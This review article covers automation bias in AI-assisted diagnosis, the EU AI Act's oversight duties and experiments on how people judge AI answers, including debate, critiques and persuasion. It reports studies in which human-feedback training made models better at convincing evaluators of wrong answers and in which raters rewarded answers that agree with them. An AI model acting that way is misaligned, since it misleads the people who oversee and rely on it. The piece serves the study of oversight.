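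These figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. The very experienced group had only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

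Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the system.

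False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the system wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so after the system marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the system had flagged those areas.

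*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experienced readers of brain scans can resist a false alarm from an AI system. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. When the system wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

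When the system marks a spot, the reader can look there and decide whether it shows anything. When the system misses a cancer, it leaves no mark to check, and the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the system. A missing mark may be as easy to neglect as the hidden numbers in Enke's experiment. But the screening readers may also have reasoned sensibly from their normal work, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and a verdict of "clear" is nearly always right. In this test, 14 of the 20 cases that the system passed as clear were cancers.

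### Doctors with wrong advice

AI systems that write out a diagnosis give doctors more to evaluate than systems that mark an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases for one group and no errors for the other.

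The physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

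The trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show that the physicians gave that advice too much weight. Even an ideal reasoner does worse with bad advice than with good advice. To show overreliance, the experimenters would have needed a group that received no advice, or a measure of how much the physicians should have trusted ChatGPT given what they knew about it. Half of the cases contained a serious planted error, and the physicians had little reason to expect so many.

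Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general habit of deferring to advice, or a form of anchoring, rather than deference to machines in particular. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way.

### When good advice goes to waste

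In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Half could use their normal reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians could have gained a lot by relying on GPT-4 more. But they had to write their own questions for it, so they may have received worse advice than it could give. Goh and colleagues also suggested that physicians stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

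An earlier radiology experiment, published in 2023, measured more directly how much weight people gave to advice. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI estimates did not on average, although the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The estimates improved diagnoses when they were close to 0 or 100 percent and made them worse when they were in between.

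Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian who combined the same information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI estimate too little weight relative to their own reading. Suppose a patient's odds of disease are 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading multiplies them by 3, and the AI estimate by 9. If the two are independent, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A radiologist who gives the AI estimate only half its weight on the log scale multiplies by 3 instead of 9 and arrives at 50%.

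They also treated the AI estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image, an error called correlation neglect. The two errors can partly cancel when the radiologist and the system agree, but the radiologists still fell well short of the Bayesian. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI system than to both.

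The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. Participants chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model make mistakes apparently put them off more than seeing a person make larger ones.

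People don't always dislike algorithms, though. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which non-experts preferred algorithmic decisions and experts did not. Its own experiment suggested a similar pattern. In it, 21 clinicians judged whether children in four case records had autism, with AI help on two of them. Trainees were right in 69% of cases when the system was right and in none when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right in 56% and 67% respectively, so the system's answer seemed to make little difference to them. But only about ten judgements in the whole experiment involved a wrong suggestion, so a few more cases could easily have changed the trainees' 0%.

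### People and AI systems together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the system and to make things worse when the system was better. The review condition predicts this, since a better system leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

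Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems much weaker than today's. Many AI systems now outperform their human reviewers on particular tasks, which makes the second case more common. Newer models might also be better at explaining when to trust them, but the experiments can't show whether they are.

The best recent evidence from real patients is more favourable to AI support. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, where two people read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. They caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

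So readers can follow some wrong advice and still do better overall with AI than without it. The results of the Swedish trial and the test with 60 selected cases are compatible, because a system that rarely misses a cancer will rarely lead a reader to miss one. But the trial had no group in which the system worked alone, so it doesn't show whether readers using the system did better than the system would have done by itself.

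The value of review may also change over time. In Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. If doctors lose practice at finding what the system misses, h falls. Sánchez warns that differences in patients or season could also explain the decline, because the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods.

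### Limits, motives or adaptation

The evidence for a cognitive limit is strongest where checking is difficult. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can check a marked spot at a glance, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has varied how hard the advice is to check while keeping the task the same.

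Eye tracking supports the idea only weakly. When readers examined cancers that the system had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without AI. This 6% decline seems too small to explain why they caught so many fewer cancers. They may have seen many of the tumours and discounted them.

A limited ability to judge reliability could lead people to trust a poor AI system too much and an excellent one too little, if they treat its advice as participants treated the cards in Augenblick and colleagues' experiments. Radiologists followed many wrong suggestions from a system that was right 70% of the time, and physicians gained little from one that scored 92% on its own. This explanation is a guess, because the radiologist and physician experiments differed in many other ways.

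Motives may matter more when someone has to act. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI, apparently deferring to it despite seeing what was on the image. They combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

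They may have wanted to avoid blame. But Sánchez notes that a doctor can face legal trouble for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, so fear of blame could lead a doctor to accept or reject a recommendation. Professional pride or worry about being replaced could also lead people to reject good advice. None of these experiments varied such motives, so attributing either error to them is also a guess.

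People also adapt their trust to the systems they have used. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* took account of radiologists' experience with older detection software, because a senior radiologist had remarked that many had found it disappointing and so might distrust AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays with help from a system that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their trust in it fell during the experiment, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong.

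Algorithm aversion could come from a habit that works with human advisers: people take an obvious mistake as a sign that the adviser is unreliable on harder cases too. That is probably true of a doctor, but it may be wrong about an AI system, which can fail on something easy and still be excellent at most of the work. The forecasting experiments don't show that this is why people abandoned the model.

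### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to name a cognitive bias. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

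When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems for employment decisions, education and law enforcement, and the original date was August 2026. For AI that forms part of regulated products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. These products include medical devices, so the 2028 date covers much of the diagnostic software in these experiments.

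Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty of awareness of automation bias only on the company that builds a system. That company controls the design and instructions, but the hospital or employer using the system controls workload, training and time pressure, which also affect how much people rely on it. The Act requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include awareness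 of automation bias, but the Act doesn't say so.

They also doubt that a breach would be easy to prove. A single wrong decision doesn't reveal a bias, and people may disagree about the right decision on questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. A company might satisfy the duty on paper by adding a warning to the manual.

### Whether awareness is enough

A general warning encourages people to distrust an AI system more without indicating when they should. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 20% of its errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 errors and overturns 45 right answers, a net loss of 25. If a warning makes her twice as likely to override the system, whether it is right or wrong, she corrects 40 errors and overturns 90 right answers, and the net loss doubles to 50. A warning improves accuracy only if her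 overrides already correct more errors than they introduce, or if the warning makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Laux and Ruschemeier recognise the danger of overcorrection, in which people wrongly reject a system's recommendations. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this error because it at least keeps the decision in human hands. That choice is defensible where the system's errors are much more harmful than the reviewer's, but it harms patients or applicants who lose the benefit of a correct recommendation.

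There is little direct evidence that awareness helps. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, but planted errors still misled them. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Debiasing training has reduced some other errors, but warnings alone have often failed, as they did with expert advice based on biased samples.

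Information about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. The physicians with cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

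The gain may have little to do with bias. The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, and anyone who used it sensibly would have done better. We also can't tell from the trial whether the general accuracy figure helped, because the physicians saw both cues together. And other models may find errors planted by an experimenter more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which they might share.

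Even so, a cue of this kind can raise h without raising f, which a general warning can't do. Explanations don't reliably do this either. Sánchez warns that an explanation the system produces after reaching its answer can increase trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that awareness is enough to correct automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research. They also suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they expect little enthusiasm for the cost. An employer could run such a test by planting known errors among real cases and measuring h and f. Planting is almost unavoidable when a system is right 98% of the time, since 1,000 ordinary cases contain only 20 errors. But the planted errors must also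 be rare, or reviewers will learn to expect them and check more carefully than usual.

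## How people judge AI answers they cannot check for themselves

A shop owner who knows no contract law might ask an AI system whether a clause in her lease is enforceable. She can't check the answer herself, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI system's verdict on a mammogram can look at the image again. The shop owner has to judge the answer by how sound the argument seems, how fluently it reads and how often the system has been right before.

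A person who cannot check an AI system's answer can use the system's past accuracy as a base rate. A convincing argument should raise her confidence above that rate only if right answers convince her more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time, and she finds 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones convincing. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1, so being convinced should raise her confidence from 75% to only 77%.

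Developers train AI models on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model learns to sound confident. People who approve a model for use can also favor confident answers over correct ones.

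Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than the people judging them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that such methods depend on facts about human reasoning, emotion and bias that only experiments can establish. They proposed having people play the part of the AI systems so that this research wouldn't have to wait for better AI, but researchers can now use real AI systems instead.

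### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each question's two possible answers, questioned an AI model and then gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

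The conversations raised the probability people assigned to the model's answer from 0.53 to 0.81. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

On average, participants trusted the model about as much as its accuracy justified. Someone who starts at 53%, and knows only that the model is right three times in four, should multiply the odds by 3 and end up at 77%. Participants multiplied the odds by about 4.5 when the model was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but on average they still moved towards the wrong ones.

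Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. When a system is right 75% of the time, review improves accuracy only if people correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they fail to accept its right ones. Here the correction rate was about twice as high.

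Even the 38% overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent. The study used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and newer models probably contradict themselves less.

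Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, as a way of making them consider the opposite. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, 73% of these participants' answers were right, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no reliable effect on how much people improved.

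The people who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues say this is because the others were more confident in a model that was usually right. With a less reliable model, that confidence could have made their scores worse.

### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

Participants in the first study spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and then did their research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

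Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help. Freelancers who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

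To see why this is a mistake, suppose that a right answer rests on six true claims and a wrong one on five true claims and one false one. A reader who is 75% sure that an answer is right checks three of its six claims at random. If the answer is wrong, she has a 50% chance of finding the false claim and rejecting the answer. If all three claims hold up, her odds that the answer is right should double from 3:1 to 6:1, which makes her 86% sure. Good research will therefore make her surer of some wrong answers, but her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 43%.

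The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the freelancers took support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion, which is confirmation bias in interpreting evidence. The choice of questions may also have contributed. GPT-4 learned from text much like the pages the freelancers were reading, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which those pages mislead a non-expert.

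We can separate these explanations by checking whether people who never saw GPT-4's answers tend to make the same mistakes. Ten people did the research without AI help and also got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored below 60%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled the scores of the people who saw them towards its own score of 75%. If so, evaluators who have seen the same answer will share its errors, and averaging their verdicts will not remove those errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group without AI help was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

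### An earlier, more hopeful result

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

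This fits a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers for certain, and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Together they will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, even though the person never spots an error in the model's reasoning. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the pair no longer does better than the model alone.

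The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the reading-comprehension half of the study. Still, the reanalysis is a reason to doubt that the earlier success would carry over to much stronger models.

### Letting two AI systems argue

The best-known proposal for scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when the other system points it out.

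*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of these judges started with a false belief about the development, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some judges chose between two statements about a detail of the development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it.

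| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52% | 62% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The improvements after debate alone and after both kinds of vote were statistically significant. This is encouraging for debate, though the judges who only read a debate started below 50% accuracy and finished only modestly above it. Their final accuracy was nine percentage points higher than that of judges with a single adviser, but with around a hundred people per condition, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

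The single adviser was also easy to beat. It argued for the wrong statement half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right 50% of the time. A real AI system argues for the answer it favours, which is usually right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a modern model that argues this way. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes instead measuring how much better an AI system scores under a method for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge.

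Other results on debate are mixed. Carro and colleagues report that early experiments found short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they hadn't fully read. Later experiments found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), many oversight experiments use tasks such as school mathematics problems, which may not resemble the work that will be hardest to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

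Voting helped because it reduces noise, but it only helps when judges are right more often than not. If three independent judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority will be right 62% of the time. If each is right 41% of the time, the majority will be right only 37% of the time. Debate seems to have raised judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it.

### Critiques and agreement

A simpler method is to have an AI system critique an answer. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In 2024 another OpenAI team found that a critic model caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers did, but its critiques also described some bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model described fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

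A critique, like a mark on a mammogram, points to a particular place that the reader can check. The people in these studies could read the code or the text being summarized. A critique may help much less if the reader can't tell whether the supposed flaw is real.

Raters may also reward answers for agreeing with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people comparing two AI answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the views of the person asking, other things being equal.

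This could come from vanity or from a reasonable distrust of answers that contradict what a rater already believes. Either way, if the rater's belief is false, a model trained on the rater's judgments learns to repeat the error.

Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers harder to spot. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that standard training on human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators, who had only a few minutes per question, but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

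### Why persuasiveness is a poor sign of truth

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of optimizing AI replies for human reactions. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this raised the chatbot's effect on opinions by 2.3 percentage points and lowered its share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

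False claims were not more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The number of claims mattered more, and the methods that produced more claims tended to produce less accurate ones.

AI systems can now produce claims much faster than any person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete at persuasion with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length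 and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across the human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

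These listeners were discussing policy, where there is often no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. Evaluators who are asked to look for errors may do better. Most of the effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But evaluators usually give their ratings straight away, when the effect is strongest.

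### Answers with an outside check

Programs can check some AI answers, so people don't have to judge those answers by how convincing they seem. Lean, for example, checks every step of a mathematical proof written as computer code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. A test in February 2026 showed why such a check is valuable. A group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems the group tested confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. Models have improved greatly since then, and developers now often supply a Lean version with their proofs.

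People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean version of it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

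A correct proof can also come with a misleading description. OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official statement of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. Lean can't settle a dispute about what a theorem means, but people have much less to check when they disagree about one statement than when they have to judge a proof of 1,147 pages.

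### When experts are the only standard

No program can check whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score the proposals again. Baig et al. could then compare each pair's preferences with those of another pair that had not taken part in the discussion.

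Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they were strongly confident in. For the final set of 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimate that researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. The best AI model's choices matched 60% of the labels.

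Agreement puts a rough limit on how accurate the experts can be, if their errors are independent. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. If the experts share a fashionable but mistaken view, they could agree just as often but be right much less often.

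The 77% also applies only to the clearer cases. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so experts with more time might agree more. A developer who trains a model on such labels would still be teaching it what experts prefer, and nobody would know how often the experts' preferences were right until someone carried out the proposed research.

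### Designing the evaluator's task

These findings suggest some ways to arrange an evaluator's work, although researchers have tested few of them directly. Any arrangement should produce better results than always accepting the model's answer. Participants in the first study scored 71%, but would have scored 75% by doing that.

Evaluators have limited attention, so developers could cap the length of answers and ask evaluators to start with the claim that the conclusion most depends on. The cap on length cut about two thirds of an AI system's claims and eliminated its advantage over coached debaters, though it must also have cut some useful information. Confirming minor claims seems to have misled the freelancers. Arguments for both sides helped people only when the model was wrong, so they are most useful where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

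The freelancers were paid for accuracy and still grew surer of wrong answers, but they had no reason to want a particular answer. When raters do prefer one answer, developers could recruit people with opposing beliefs, as Carro and colleagues did, and check whether the ratings follow those beliefs. Developers could also hide the raters' beliefs from the model. The debaters in that experiment never learned what the judges believed, so they could not tailor their arguments to those beliefs.

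People may trust fluent speakers out of a habit that suits dealing with other people. A person who can instantly list thirty relevant facts about contract law has probably studied it, but an AI system can do this whether or not its conclusion is right. If this explanation is correct, evaluators need a different cue, such as the system's record on similar questions with known answers, or a formal check where one exists.

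To reduce noise, evaluators should independently record their verdicts and confidence before anyone combines them. Weighted voting gave the most accurate results after debate, while discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. Some evaluators should also do their research without seeing the model's answer. The ten people who did so varied widely in accuracy, but they had not all started from the same mistakes.
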